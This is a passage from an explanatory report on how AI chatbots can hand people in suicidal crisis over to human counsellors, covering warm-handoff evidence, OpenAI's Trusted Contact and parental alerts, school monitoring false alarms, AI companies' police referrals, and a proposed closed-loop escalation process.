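A chatbot could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose it is helping Maya decide where to put the tablets when the counsellor joins. If the chatbot goes silent and the counsellor starts with her lost job, Maya has been connected to someone, but the tablets are still within reach. That is why the hospital counsellor's return visit is worth copying. Once the counsellor has left, the chatbot could ask Maya how it went and whether there is anything she still needs to do tonight.

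Reaching the responder probably matters more in a crisis than it did in EQUIP. An enrolled smoker still has to avoid smoking for months, whereas for Maya the conversation with the counsellor is a large part of the help she needs tonight. This is a reason to expect a live connection to help more in a crisis, but EQUIP did not test that.

### When the service makes the call

*Ask-Advise-Connect* (Vidrine et al., 2013) found a larger relative gain in enrolment. The trial matched clinics in pairs and randomised them to have staff either connect smokers to a quitline or offer them a referral card with a number on it and encourage them to ring. According to The Oncology Pharmacist's *Beyond Referral for Smoking Cessation*, 7.8% of all smokers identified at the connecting clinics enrolled in treatment, compared with 0.6% at the clinics that offered cards.

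The trial's method was closer to a callback than a live transfer, although MD Anderson (2013), the cancer centre that led it, described the smokers as "directly connected" to the quitline. In *Efficacy of Ask Advise Connect in a Safety Net Healthcare System*, a trial of the same approach at ten public clinics in Houston, staff sent the quitline the names and phone numbers of willing smokers once a day, and the quitline rang them within 48 hours.

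The 7.8% isn't directly comparable with EQUIP's 99.6%, because it is a share of every smoker the clinics found, including those who did not want to quit, while EQUIP counted only people who had already agreed to take part. Vidrine and colleagues' method enrolled 13 times as many people as a card, and a live transfer in EQUIP enrolled 1.7 times as many as a callback. The patients were too different for those ratios to be multiplied, but they suggest that much of the benefit comes from no longer relying on the patient to call, even when the connection isn't immediate.

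A sender can also go beyond a live connection and start treatment. D'Onofrio, O'Connor and colleagues (2015), in *Emergency department-initiated buprenorphine/naloxone treatment for opioid dependence*, randomised emergency patients with opioid dependence to three approaches. The first group got a referral. The second got a short counselling session and help with arranging treatment. The third got a short session, a first supply of buprenorphine, which eases withdrawal and craving, and a referral to primary care for ten weeks of follow-up.

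Starting buprenorphine in the emergency department increased the share of patients in addiction treatment 30 days later, as Weinstein and Walley report in *Initiation of Buprenorphine in the Emergency Department Increased Opioid Treatment Engagement*. Counselling with help arranging treatment did not do detectably better than a referral alone. According to Psychiatric Times, 11% of patients who started buprenorphine used inpatient addiction treatment, compared with 37% of those given a referral and 35% of those given counselling and help arranging treatment.

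This result casts doubt on whether a friendly conversation and some practical help are enough. It does not isolate the effect of starting buprenorphine early, because the buprenorphine group also had a definite place to continue treatment. But it suggests that people are more likely to stay in care when the first contact gives them something that works.

The nearest equivalent to buprenorphine that a chatbot could offer Maya while she waits may be a safety plan, though it is less powerful. The plan is a written list of warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and steps to put dangerous items out of reach. Saltz and Leibowicz note that telling someone to call 988 is not a safety plan. The chatbot could start one with Maya, and the counsellor could correct and finish it. If the counsellor never arrived, Maya would at least have a draft. The opioid trial is a good reason to test this,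 but it doesn't show that a plan drafted with a chatbot would keep anyone safe.

### Warm handoffs into mental health care

The evidence from mental health care is closer to Maya's situation but weaker. Saltz and Leibowicz write that research has found warm handoffs significantly more effective than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. *Correlation of warm handoffs versus electronic referrals and engagement with mental health services* (Anand and Desai, 2023) made that comparison at a paediatric clinic in Brooklyn with mental health services on site. As its title indicates, the study was correlational, so it cannot show that the handoff caused any difference in engagement.

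Several other observational studies link warm handoffs to better attendance. In one, cited in *Developing an innovative pediatric integrated mental health care program*, attendance at children's first appointments was 78% with warm handoffs and 51% without. Among 197 patients at an urban clinic, 45% attended after a warm handoff and 24% after a standard referral. Even a short meeting may help. *Brief introductions to increase engagement with integrated psychology services in primary care* (2025), a study of 171 patients, found better attendance among those who had briefly met a member of the psychology team before their appointment.

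The largest of these studies found no benefit. Pace, Gergen-Barnett and colleagues (2018), in *Warm Handoffs and Attendance at Initial Integrated Behavioral Health Appointments*, examined the records of 2,690 patients at a Boston hospital that mainly serves people on low incomes. Doctors had introduced 21% of them to a mental health clinician in person. Overall, 40% attended their first appointment. After adjustment for diagnosis, waiting time and other factors, the odds of attending were almost the same with or without a warm handoff (odds ratio 0.96, interval 0.79 to 1.18). Patients were more likely to attend if the appointment was within 30 days, and more likely still if it was on the same day.

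Patients who get a warm handoff may already differ from those who don't, and this selection bias could explain results in either direction. Patients who agree to stay for an introduction may be keener on treatment than those who leave, and so more likely to attend anyway, which would make the handoff look more effective than it is. Pace and colleagues suspect the opposite bias in Boston, where doctors may have saved personal introductions for the patients they thought least likely to come back. They also suggest that clinicians in a busy clinic may not have had time to do the handoffs well.

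*Health evaluation and referral assistant*, a trial with smokers in emergency departments, found that 16.7% of the intervention group had been in contact with a provider after a month, roughly double the 7.6% in the control group. The difference within the intervention group was much larger. Of the 72 people who had an active "dynamic referral", 44.4% had been in contact with a provider, compared with 2.0% of the 138 who had only a list of providers. However, the trial did not randomise people between those two options, and those who got the active referral were probably more interested to begin with, so this 22-fold difference probably overstates the effect of active referral.

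There is little randomised evidence on live introductions to mental health care. *Examining the Utility of a Telehealth Warm Handoff in Integrated Primary Care* (Fountaine, Iyar and Lutes, 2023) tested the remote version, which most resembles what a chatbot could do. The study asked 560 Canadian students to imagine a video appointment with their doctor and showed each of them one of three endings. Students who saw the doctor introduce a mental health clinician on the call had 42% higher odds of expecting to accept the referral, and 87% higher odds of expecting to continue treatment, than students who saw an ordinary referral to an outside service.

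These are predictions about an imaginary appointment, and Koko's users showed how poor such predictions can be. Some of the effect came from the setting, because students who saw an ordinary referral within the same clinic were also more likely to expect to continue. The introduction also came from the students' own imagined doctor, and nobody knows whether one from a chatbot would inspire the same confidence, particularly in someone who chose the chatbot because they feared being judged by a person.

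A referral process that gets more people to a first appointment can also get more people to the next one. 2 Minute Medicine summarises a study of a new referral process for children's mental health care, in which 80.5% of the intervention group completed a first screening visit, compared with 64.0% of the control group. After that visit, the two groups were about equally likely to attend the full intake appointment. Multiplying the attendance rates for the two appointments gives about 65% of the intervention group completing both, compared with 53% of the control group.

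### Five designs for a chatbot

A chatbot company could build a direct connection in several ways, which differ in how much the user has to do and what happens when nobody answers.

| Design | How it works | What is most likely to break |
|---|---|---|
| One-tap call | A button opens the user's phone with the number ready | The user waits on hold alone, or cannot speak because someone is in the next room. The chatbot does not learn whether anyone answered. |
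| Chat transfer in the same window | A counsellor's messages replace the chatbot's | Closing the window ends the contact. The user may doubt that the counsellor is human. |
| Three-way conversation | The chatbot introduces the counsellor and stays for the first exchange | The user keeps talking to the chatbot, which replies faster, or gets conflicting advice. |
| Booked callback | The service rings or texts at an agreed time | The user misses the call, ignores an unknown number or has changed their mind. Another person in the home may answer. |
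| Staying until a human answers | The chatbot keeps talking to the user and follows their place in the queue | The wait has no clear end, or the user settles for the chatbot and stops waiting. |

Waiting is a problem for every design that connects people live, because connecting them faster does not add counsellors. Clinics have the same problem. In a comparison of 17 primary care practices, the five that mostly used warm handoffs had more mental health staff per clinician and shorter, more flexible appointments. *When AI Listens First* (2026) uses a mathematical model of a helpline queue to study when an AI system should be the first contact, to assess callers and support them emotionally. Such a model can help a helpline plan, but trials are needed to show whether distressed people will accept the arrangement.

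A chatbot that waits with the user should give an honest estimate of the time left and update it. This requires the crisis service to send the chatbot information about its queue and a signal when a counsellor picks up. With an ordinary phone link, the chatbot can only ask the user afterwards whether anyone answered. If the wait becomes too long, the chatbot could offer another service or a callback while the user keeps their place in the queue.

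Callbacks suit someone who wants help but is not in immediate danger. A delay of up to 48 hours may be tolerable for a person who wants to stop smoking, but it would be dangerous for someone who might act tonight. Even in EQUIP, where patients had agreed to the referral and had a phone, about 40% of the fax group never enrolled. A crisis callback would have to come within minutes. The user should choose between a call and a text, and decide what the caller may say if someone else picks up.

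Opening hours, language and location can prevent a connection. A chatbot can reply in Portuguese at four in the morning, but the nearest crisis service may have no counsellor who can. Crisis Text Line (2026), an American service with trained volunteer counsellors, lists text, WhatsApp and web chat for English, and text and WhatsApp for Spanish. The system should check that a suitable counsellor is available before it offers one. It should also ask which country the user is in, because a counsellor elsewhere may be able to listen well but not know how to send an ambulance. An IP address can indicate the wrong country when someone is travelling or using a VPN.

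Repeated questions are harder to avoid, because even with a good summary the counsellor has to ask about immediate danger again. The answer may have changed, or the chatbot may have misunderstood it. The chatbot can warn the user that this will happen and explain why. Otherwise, a question such as "have you taken anything tonight?" may sound as if nobody was listening the first time.

Before a chat transfer, the system should ask for a phone number and for permission to use it if the connection drops or the window closes, as the chatbot did with Maya. It should also tell the user who can read the new conversation. A transfer within the same window could send a crisis counselling session through the chatbot company's servers, unlike today's links to separate helplines, and some users would reasonably refuse that.

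For a user like Maya, who will text but does not want to phone, the best option is probably a chat transfer in which the chatbot stays until the counsellor writes, introduces them and then stops writing. The callback would be the backup. Someone who prefers to talk should get the one-tap call, and someone who has already taken an overdose needs an ambulance first.

### What was running in late 2026

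The published features of the leading general-purpose chatbots are still at the simple end of this range. The helpline links from OpenAI and Google start a new conversation with a service, but neither company's chatbot introduces the user to a counsellor or waits until one answers.

ThroughLine, which supplies ChatGPT's helpline listings, also sells a "conversational guide". In *For Trust & Safety Teams*, it advertises that the guide either resolves a user's concern or connects them to help, and it offers access to more than 1,500 services in over 170 countries. This is the vendor's own description, and "connects" could mean anything from showing a link to bringing in a counsellor. Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have published how many users follow their helpline links, or how many of those reach a person.

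## Alerts to contacts, parents and emergency services

Every design for a direct connection requires the user to agree to talk to someone. An alert goes to another person, so it can bring help to a user who has closed the chat or refused every helpline. But the user no longer decides whether to involve someone else, and the person who receives the alert has not seen the conversation.

### How Trusted Contact works

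Trusted Contact, which OpenAI launched in May 2026, is an optional ChatGPT feature for adults with personal accounts. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* sets out the steps. The user chooses one adult and enters that person's email address and, preferably, phone number. ChatGPT sends the person an invitation that explains the role, and they have a week to accept. If they decline or don't reply, OpenAI tells the user, who can choose someone else.

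Once the contact has accepted, software monitors the user's conversations for talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern. When it flags a conversation, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to reach out to the contact and suggests ways to start the conversation. A small team of trained staff then reviews the case, which OpenAI aims to do in under an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a brief message by email, text, WhatsApp or in-app notification.

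The warning may be the most useful step, because a user who texts their friend then can explain things in their own words. A user who fears the alert also has time to leave or to remove the contact in the settings.

The one-hour target for review is long compared with the minute or so that Koko's moderators needed, though they were judging a short post and did not have to decide whether to alert anyone. The target also covers only the review, and a contact who is asleep may not see the notice until morning, which is too late for someone who has taken an overdose. OpenAI tells users that the feature is not an emergency service.

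### What the contact learns

OpenAI's sample notice can be set against the five parts of an I-PASS handoff.

| Part of the handoff | What the contact receives | What the contact does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | A statement that there may be a serious safety concern | Whether the danger is tonight |
| Summary | The fact that the user discussed suicide | What the user said, and what led up to it |
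| Actions | A request to reach out, with a link to advice | Any specific task, such as taking away tablets |
| Contingency plan | Advice to call emergency services or a helpline if worried about immediate safety | Where the user is |
| Read-back | Nothing | Whether they have understood the situation correctly |

Most of these gaps protect the user's privacy, and a friend needs less history than a counsellor does. The lack of a reply option is harder to justify. OpenAI describes no way for the contact to report that they have spoken to the user, or have tried and failed, so ChatGPT cannot distinguish a friend who is on the way from one who has not seen the notice. A button marked "I've reached them" would disclose nothing from the conversation, although OpenAI would have to decide what to do if nobody pressed it.

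Suppose Maya had named her sister as her contact in the spring and agreed to alerts. Her sister could then get one on Thursday night, even though Maya does not want to ring her. Her sister would learn that Maya had discussed suicide, but not that there are tablets in the flat or that Maya was dreading this call. If Maya's reluctance comes up in conversation, the chatbot could ask whether she wants to name someone else, ideally well before a crisis.

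### A feature that few users may have seen

In September 2026 NPR looked for ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature as an ordinary user might. The reporter, her editor and several other users had never seen a prompt about it. A colleague who had never used ChatGPT created an account and saw no mention of the feature. When asked about it by voice, the chatbot suggested that the user might be thinking of another app, and did not confirm that the feature existed until the reporter corrected it. OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact did not yet work with voice, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to people who type about suicidal thoughts. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

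The number of people alerts can help is limited by how many users have named a contact. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of users in serious danger have a contact, that the software and reviewers catch 60% of those cases, and that half of the contacts reach the user in time. The feature would then help 1.5% of the people who need it. If half of users had a contact, it would help 15%, even with no improvement in the software.

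Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to all users before any emergency. In focus groups, people who have suicidal thoughts or have survived an attempt likewise told the psychologist Ursula Whiteside that they wanted to choose someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly. But these participants already belonged to peer support groups, so they may value human contact more than most users. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, doubted that people who have never told anyone would respond to a chatbot's suggestion, because many believe they are a burden.

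### Alerts to parents

Parents of teenage users can get similar alerts, but the teenager does not choose who receives them. When the alerts began in autumn 2025, they were likely to arrive hours after the software flagged a conversation, according to MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death*. That is slower than the target OpenAI later set for Trusted Contact.

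OpenAI has since widened the grounds for an alert. According to a July 2026 update to *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar*, the Swedish version of its announcement, OpenAI also notifies parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity. The company does not intend this to cover fiction, gaming, discussion of the news or general anger. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens* reports that signs of an eating disorder can also lead to a notice. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI is working on another alert for when it pauses a teenager's account over repeated discussion of violence.

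None of this works unless a parent has linked their account. A teenager can undo the link, though the parent is then notified. OpenAI also has to recognise that the user is under 18, and it estimates age from behaviour and other signals. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that the Family Online Safety Institute tested the earlier controls with a simulated teenager's account in November 2025 and found weaknesses in age checks and delays in enforcement. The test predates the current teen version, so the problems may no longer exist.

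A parent can lock away medicines, sit up all night or drive to a hospital, which a distant friend cannot do. But some teenagers are in distress because a parent hits them, or because they are hiding something the parent would punish. Alerting that parent could put them in more danger. Reviewers who see this in a conversation need to be able to withhold the alert and direct the teenager to another adult or a child protection service.

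### False alarms in schools

Chatbot companies have published almost nothing about how often their alerts are wrong, but some data is available from schools. Thousands of American school districts use software such as Gaggle or Lightspeed Alert to scan what students write on school accounts and devices. Lurye (2025) obtained data from the district of Lawrence, Kansas, for *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, an Associated Press investigation. Gaggle had raised more than 1,200 alerts there in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 caused by homework. One student reported that the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because the essay contained the words "mental health".

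If about a third of Gaggle's alerts deserved attention, that share is much higher than the roughly 5% in the earlier illustration of a classifier on a general-purpose chatbot. However, an alert in Lawrence could count as a real issue even if no one was in crisis, and Gaggle also looks for threats and nudity. The data do not show how many students in danger it missed.

Alerts can also be about a large share of students. Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 students in Vancouver, Washington, about 10% of the district, within a year, according to Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. At the district's arts school, the share was about one in four. One student there had to go to the principal's office after writing a short story with a mildly violent scene. A counsellor at another school in the district defended even false alarms because they gave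 her a reason to meet students she did not know.

That defence is reasonable if the worst result is an awkward talk with a counsellor, but an alert can also lead to an arrest. Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police. When a 13-year-old girl there made an offensive joke in a chat with friends, Gaggle's software flagged it and police arrested her the same morning. Her mother said that officers strip-searched the girl and that she spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive told the Associated Press that the school had not used the product as intended and that he wished it had treated the joke as a teachable moment.

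The sender of an alert cannot control what the recipient does with it, so the harm of a false alarm depends heavily on who receives it and what rules they follow. A developer should find out both before choosing an alert threshold.

The benefits are poorly documented. Officials in Lawrence credit the software with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Gaggle has claimed that it saved 5,790 lives between 2018 and 2023, but the digital rights group EFF objects that the company designed the measure itself and keeps the workings of its software secret. Supporting either claim would require comparing similar districts with and without the software.

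### Active rescue

A crisis line counsellor ordinarily starts by asking about suicidal thoughts, a plan, access to means and whether the person has already done something. The counsellor then tries to agree with the person on a way to make the next few hours safer, such as giving their tablets to a neighbour. If the danger is immediate and the person cannot or will not agree to anything that reduces it, the counsellor sends emergency services, which is called active rescue. Saltz and Leibowicz describe hotlines calling law enforcement in such cases, so the first responder to arrive may be a police officer.

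Crisis lines rarely call emergency services. Koko told users who feared the police that it happens in fewer than 1% of cases. But that figure includes people who call because they are lonely or worried about a friend, and the chance is higher for someone who has a suicide plan and the means to carry it out. If, for example, one caller in ten were at high risk and all the rescues involved that group, a 1% rate overall would mean 10% for them. A chatbot that quotes the 1% figure to a high-risk user would falsely reassure them.

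The harms people describe include police violence and involuntary admission. Florida's Baker Act allows authorities to require a mental health evaluation for someone who poses a risk to themselves or others. Lurye reports that in Florida's Polk County school district, which has more than 100,000 students, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations. That is about one for every seven alerts. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told the Associated Press that many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging.

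This evidence is mostly testimony, and it does not establhow often active rescue harms people or how many it saves. Some of the 72 students may have been in real danger. But involuntary admission is a serious intervention, and one for every seven alerts is a high rate for software that flagged so much homework in another district.

An AI company is also less well placed than a crisis line to send emergency help. A counsellor can ask what has changed in the last ten minutes and keep the person talking until the ambulance arrives, while a company reviewer reads what the user has already written and may not know where the user is. By the time the police arrive, the user may have calmed down, gone to a friend's house or collapsed.

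### When AI companies contact the police

In August 2025, OpenAI's reviewers could refer a case to the police if it involved an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but the company did not refer self-harm cases.

A mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, tested the first half of that policy six months later, in February 2026. The attacker, who was 18, shot eight people dead, wounded roughly 25 others and then killed herself, according to the Canadian police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025. Reviewers banned it but found no credible and imminent planning, so they did not tell the police. She had also used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

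O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave this account in a letter to Canada's AI minister. By then OpenAI had loosened its criteria so that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before reviewers could make a referral. O'Leary wrote that the company would have reported the user's account under the new rules. She also promised Canadian police a direct point of contact. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police.

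Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. Police would have received a troubling conversation that contained no clear plan, eight months before the shooting, and would have had to decide what to do. But the ban alone gave nobody outside the company a chance to act.

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it "may" refer imminent threats to the police, but by April 2026 it had dropped the "may". It made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not break the total down by country, give a figure for any earlier quarter or report how many referrals led to arrests. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests for user data from governments in the first half of the year. The company now seems to volunteer information far more often than the authorities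 ask for it in an emergency.

Individual cases suggest what a referral can and cannot do. 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, describes a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida who told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed the records to the local sheriff about six days before his arrest. Detectives compared the records with texts he had sent her. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. The police had independent evidence, and the woman in danger did not know about the threats he had typed.

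In a more contested case in Brazil, OpenAI's report reached the authorities through the FBI, and police arrested a farmer on suspicion of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody. Rijo reports that his lawyer denies he is guilty and argues that investigators received only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators lacked evidence that could show, for instance, whether the chatbot had encouraged him or had treated the exchange as fiction.

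Anthropic also makes referrals. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, reports that a Florida woman faces a felony charge after the company reported her conversations with Claude. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two referrals within six weeks and criticises Anthropic for not publishing the threshold for either. Outside scrutiny would be especially useful for the other referral, which concerned a user in San Francisco who had allegedly threatened Anthropic's own chief executive.

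The self-harm part of OpenAI's policy appears to remain in place despite these developments, and 虎嗅网's article still described it in August 2026. The main exception under discussion is still for teenagers whose parents the company cannot reach. Altman has said this exception "may be reasonable", according to ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT may alert authorities when it detects suicidal thoughts in minors*.

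There is a good argument for treating danger to others differently from suicide risk. A potential victim has not agreed to any risk and may not know about it, while a police visit can injure the suicidal person it is meant to protect. But the two dangers often occur together. The analyst in Florida wrote that he would shoot his former girlfriend and then himself, and the Tumbler Ridge attacker died by suicide. Also, if an adult without a trusted contact writes that they have taken an overdose and then stops replying, nothing in OpenAI's published procedure would bring anyone to them, although an ambulance might save their life.

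### Consent and confidentiality

Clinicians promise confidentiality too, but they may break it when someone's life is in imminent danger. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's highest court ruled that therapists have a duty to protect people their patients seriously threaten. When a patient is suicidal, the usual justification for disclosure is that a crisis can impair judgement and often passes, whereas death is irreversible. A good therapist explains these limits before treatment begins, so the patient knows what could lead to a disclosure.

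A chatbot company can disclose user data without the same obligations as a clinician. An article on 虎嗅网 notes that the US Stored Communications Act permits platforms to hand over user data voluntarily in an emergency, but sets no specific safety standard for them. The company therefore chooses its own threshold for disclosure. It has also never examined the user, and may be relying on a few paragraphs that a clinician would have followed up with questions.

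The main objection to wider reporting is that people who expect a report will stop disclosing, so the chatbot will be unable to refer them to anyone. Surveys find that many people fear the police or other consequences of telling someone, but this fear does not always stop them from seeking help. Many of Koko's reluctant users reported contacting a crisis service within hours. However, they chose to make contact themselves, which is different from learning that a company has alerted someone on their behalf.

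Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published evidence on whether users have disclosed less since alerts and referrals began. If most people have never heard of these policies, as NPR's experience with Trusted Contact suggests, the deterrent effect may be small so far and could grow as arrests make the news. But if users keep disclosing only because they don't know about the policies, a company can't claim that they consented to them.

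There is little evidence that overriding consent saves lives. Litman's estimate of deaths among people at high risk implies that most interventions based on that label alone would involve people who would have survived the next couple of years anyway. This is a reason to reserve unrequested rescue for signs of immediate danger, such as an overdose in progress, when death is much more likely and a few minutes can matter.

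Advance consent avoids much of the conflict. A chatbot could ask new users whom to contact in an emergency, as a doctor's receptionist does, and ask again every few months in case relationships change. It could also let them set conditions, such as "ask me first unless I've already hurt myself" or "never my father". People who have lived through suicidal crises asked Whiteside for something close to this. Advance consent would not help a user who names nobody and refuses an ambulance after an overdose. A clinician could break confidentiality to save that person, and a company that won't do so should tell users before they depend on its chatbot.

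## Who is responsible until help arrives, and afterwards

Somebody has to look after a user from the time a system refers them until a responder takes over. That gap may last two minutes or a whole night. Hospitals have a similar gap, and patients come to harm in it when each side believes the other is in charge.

### How both sides let go

A full handoff between clinicians transfers information, responsibility and the authority to act, according to *Improved Accuracy and Quality of Information During Emergency Department Care Transitions*. When an emergency department admits a patient, the information can be transferred before the other two. The emergency doctor describes the case to a ward doctor, but the patient may then wait hours for a bed.

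In *Dropping the baton*, Horwitz, Meredith and colleagues (2009) asked 264 emergency and ward staff at one hospital about patients who had come to harm because the two departments communicated badly. Of the 139 who replied, 40 reported harm or a near miss, and they described 36 specific incidents. Six of the patients had to move from a ward to intensive care. Although the questions were only about communication, staff also blamed crowding, heavy workloads and uncertainty over who should follow the patient up. The survey relies on what staff remembered, so it cannot show how often such incidents happen.

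In a 2008 interview with Today's Hospitalist, *Why hospitalists and ED doctors “drop the baton”*, Horwitz explained how responsibility for a patient gets lost. Most ward doctors think the emergency doctor is responsible for a patient who is still in the emergency department, but the emergency doctor has already handed the patient over and mentally moved on. If the shift then changes, the next emergency doctor may hear only that the patient has pneumonia and will be leaving shortly. Such a brief handoff is fine for most patients but dangerous for someone with severe asthma. Tests get lost in the same way, because the ward doctor wants the test, the emergency doctor orders it, and neither is sure who should read the result.

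Hardly any of the emergency doctors could describe an incident, because nobody had told them what happened to their patients afterwards. A chatbot company that never hears back from a crisis line is equally unlikely to learn of its mistakes. A user waiting in a crisis line's queue is much like the patient waiting for a bed, because the chatbot has referred them and the counsellor has not yet started helping.

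Responsibility can also lapse after a patient goes home. *Patient safety concerns arising from test results that return after hospital discharge* (Roy and colleagues, 2005) followed 2,644 patients from two hospitals, 41% of whom had at least one test result arrive after they left. A reviewer judged 191 of the 2,033 late results potentially important enough to act on. Doctors answered questions about 105 of these and had been unaware of 65. They agreed that 24 of the 65 called for action, and that eight were urgent. The researchers could not tell whether any patient came to harm as a result.

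One reason is that discharge summaries often omit pending tests, so a result can arrive when nobody is expecting it. American Medical News (2009) reports a study in which only a quarter of discharge summaries mentioned any pending result, and 13% listed them all. AHRQ PSNet adds that only 67% of summaries gave details of the doctor responsible for follow-up.

AHRQ PSNet's *Treatment Challenges After Discharge* describes a man whose urine culture came back two days after he left hospital, showing that the antibiotic trimethoprim–sulfamethoxazole would not work against his infection. The admitting nurse noticed the result only when his family later brought him back, confused and with severe sepsis. A column on MDedge argues that a hospital doctor's duty shrinks after discharge but does not disappear, and that the doctor should make sure somebody will follow up on important late results.

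### Nine steps of a closed loop

In a closed loop, the sender learns whether the handoff arrived and what the receiver did about it. *Closing the Loop* (2017) sets out such a process for referrals from family doctors to specialists. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement and CRICO, a malpractice insurer, convened the expert panel that produced it. Between 2006 and 2015, CRICO had identified 46 claims involving referrals, at a cost of $11 million.

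| Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| 1. The family doctor orders a referral | Chooses the wrong specialist or leaves out how urgent it is |
| 2. The doctor's practice sends it to the specialist | Does not explain what the specialist should find out |
| 3. The specialist and the insurer approve it | One of them refuses or takes too long |
| 4. Somebody books the appointment | Doctor, specialist and patient each expect another to do it |
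| 5. The patient sees the specialist | The patient misses the appointment and nobody follows up |
| 6. The specialist tells the patient the plan | The patient does not understand it |
| 7. The specialist tells the family doctor the plan | The family doctor does not know that a report has come |
| 8. The family doctor acknowledges it | Nobody has agreed whether this means taking over the follow-up |
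| 9. The family doctor goes over the plan with the patient | No treatment plan comes out of the specialist's report |

Four of the nine steps come after the appointment. A chatbot that shows a helpline number completes roughly the first step and leaves the rest to the user. IHI, by contrast, recommends that practices never leave patients and families solely responsible for follow-up.

The panel also wanted both sides to agree in advance on what words such as "urgent" and "closed" mean, how long each step should take, and what to do when a step fails. For example, they might agree that the specialist's office tells the family doctor after three failed attempts to reach the patient. This advice is expert opinion, not a trial result. One study that the panel cites found communication breakdowns in about 7% of referrals even within a comprehensive electronic record.

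### Seven states for an AI escalation

A crisis needs a shorter process, with time limits measured in minutes. The sequence below applies the panel's principles to the case of a user who agrees to a text chat with a counsellor. The five-minute limit on a sent request comes from the American 988 crisis line. The other times are proposals that a company and a crisis service would need to test.

| State | Meaning | Owner | Time limit | If the limit passes |
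|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | The system judges that the user needs a person | Company's duty team | 1 minute | Show a crisis number anyway |
| Offered | The chatbot has proposed a responder | Company's duty team | 5 minutes | Ask what is in the way, and keep the number on the screen |
| Accepted | The user has agreed | Company's duty team | 2 minutes to check the summary | Send the request with a note that the user has not checked the summary |
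| Sent | The request has gone to a crisis service | Company's duty team | 5 minutes | Try a second service and tell the user |
| Received | A counsellor has taken the case | Crisis service | 1 minute | Pass the case to another counsellor |
| Contact made | The user and counsellor are talking | Crisis service | Ring within 5 minutes if the chat drops | Follow the service's emergency procedure |
| Closed | The counsellor has recorded the outcome and any next step | Whoever the record names | As agreed with the user | Reopen the case |

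These limits assume that the user is not in immediate physical danger and does not need an ambulance first.

Every owner is a person or a team, since software cannot be held accountable for a failure. The duty team could act on an alarm showing that a request has gone unanswered for five minutes, without having to read the conversation.

Responsibility should pass to the crisis service at "received", when a counsellor takes the case. An automatic delivery receipt shows only that a computer got the message. A counsellor's read-back to the user counts as acceptance only if the service has agreed that it does. The company stays responsible until the counsellor takes the case, even if this means both sides briefly believe they are in charge. The user might get two messages asking how they are, which is a much smaller problem than getting none.

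"Closed" needs an equally strict definition. If a user shuts the window after two messages, the case is still unresolved, and a company that recorded it as closed would hide the kind of loss the process is meant to catch.

None of this works unless a crisis service has agreed to it. A chatbot can pass on information but has no clinical responsibility or authority to transfer, so the service has to take these on itself. IHI recommends written agreements between doctors and specialists about who does what. A similar agreement with a crisis line would have to cover opening hours, emergency calls, and who takes over when a counsellor's shift ends. It should also specify when the counsellor would call for more help, because *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition* lists such thresholds among the things handed over when a patient moves to a ward.

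### When the first service does not answer

Suppose Maya accepts the offer of a counsellor at half past eleven. She has tablets at home and has not said whether she has taken anything.

| Time | What happens | State | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23:30 | Maya accepts and reads the summary | Accepted | Company |
| 23:32 | The system sends the request, and an automatic receipt comes back | Sent | Company |
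| 23:34 | The chatbot asks again whether she has taken anything. She says no. | Sent | Company |
| 23:37 | Nobody has taken the case. The system tries a second service, tells Maya, and alerts the duty team. | Sent | Company |
| 23:40 | A counsellor at the second service takes the case, and the system cancels the first request | Received | Second service |
| 23:41 | The counsellor writes to Maya and she replies | Contact made | Second service |
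| 00:20 | They agree that a neighbour will keep the tablets, and that the service will ring on Friday at 18:00 | Contact made | Second service |
| Friday 18:00 | Maya does not answer | Contact made | Second service |
| Friday 18:30 | She answers the second call and says she will see her doctor on Monday | Contact made | Second service |
| Monday 17:00 | She confirms that she went, and the doctor's practice has agreed to take over her follow-up | Closed | Doctor's practice |

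At 23:37, the software treated five minutes of silence from the first service as a failure and acted on it. If Maya had only been given a helpline link, the company would not have known that anything had gone wrong, and she would have had to find a second service herself.

Cancelling the request to the first service also matters. Otherwise a counsellor there might open it at midnight and write to Maya while she was talking to someone else, or see that another service had replied and assume that all was well.

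### What the chatbot should do meanwhile

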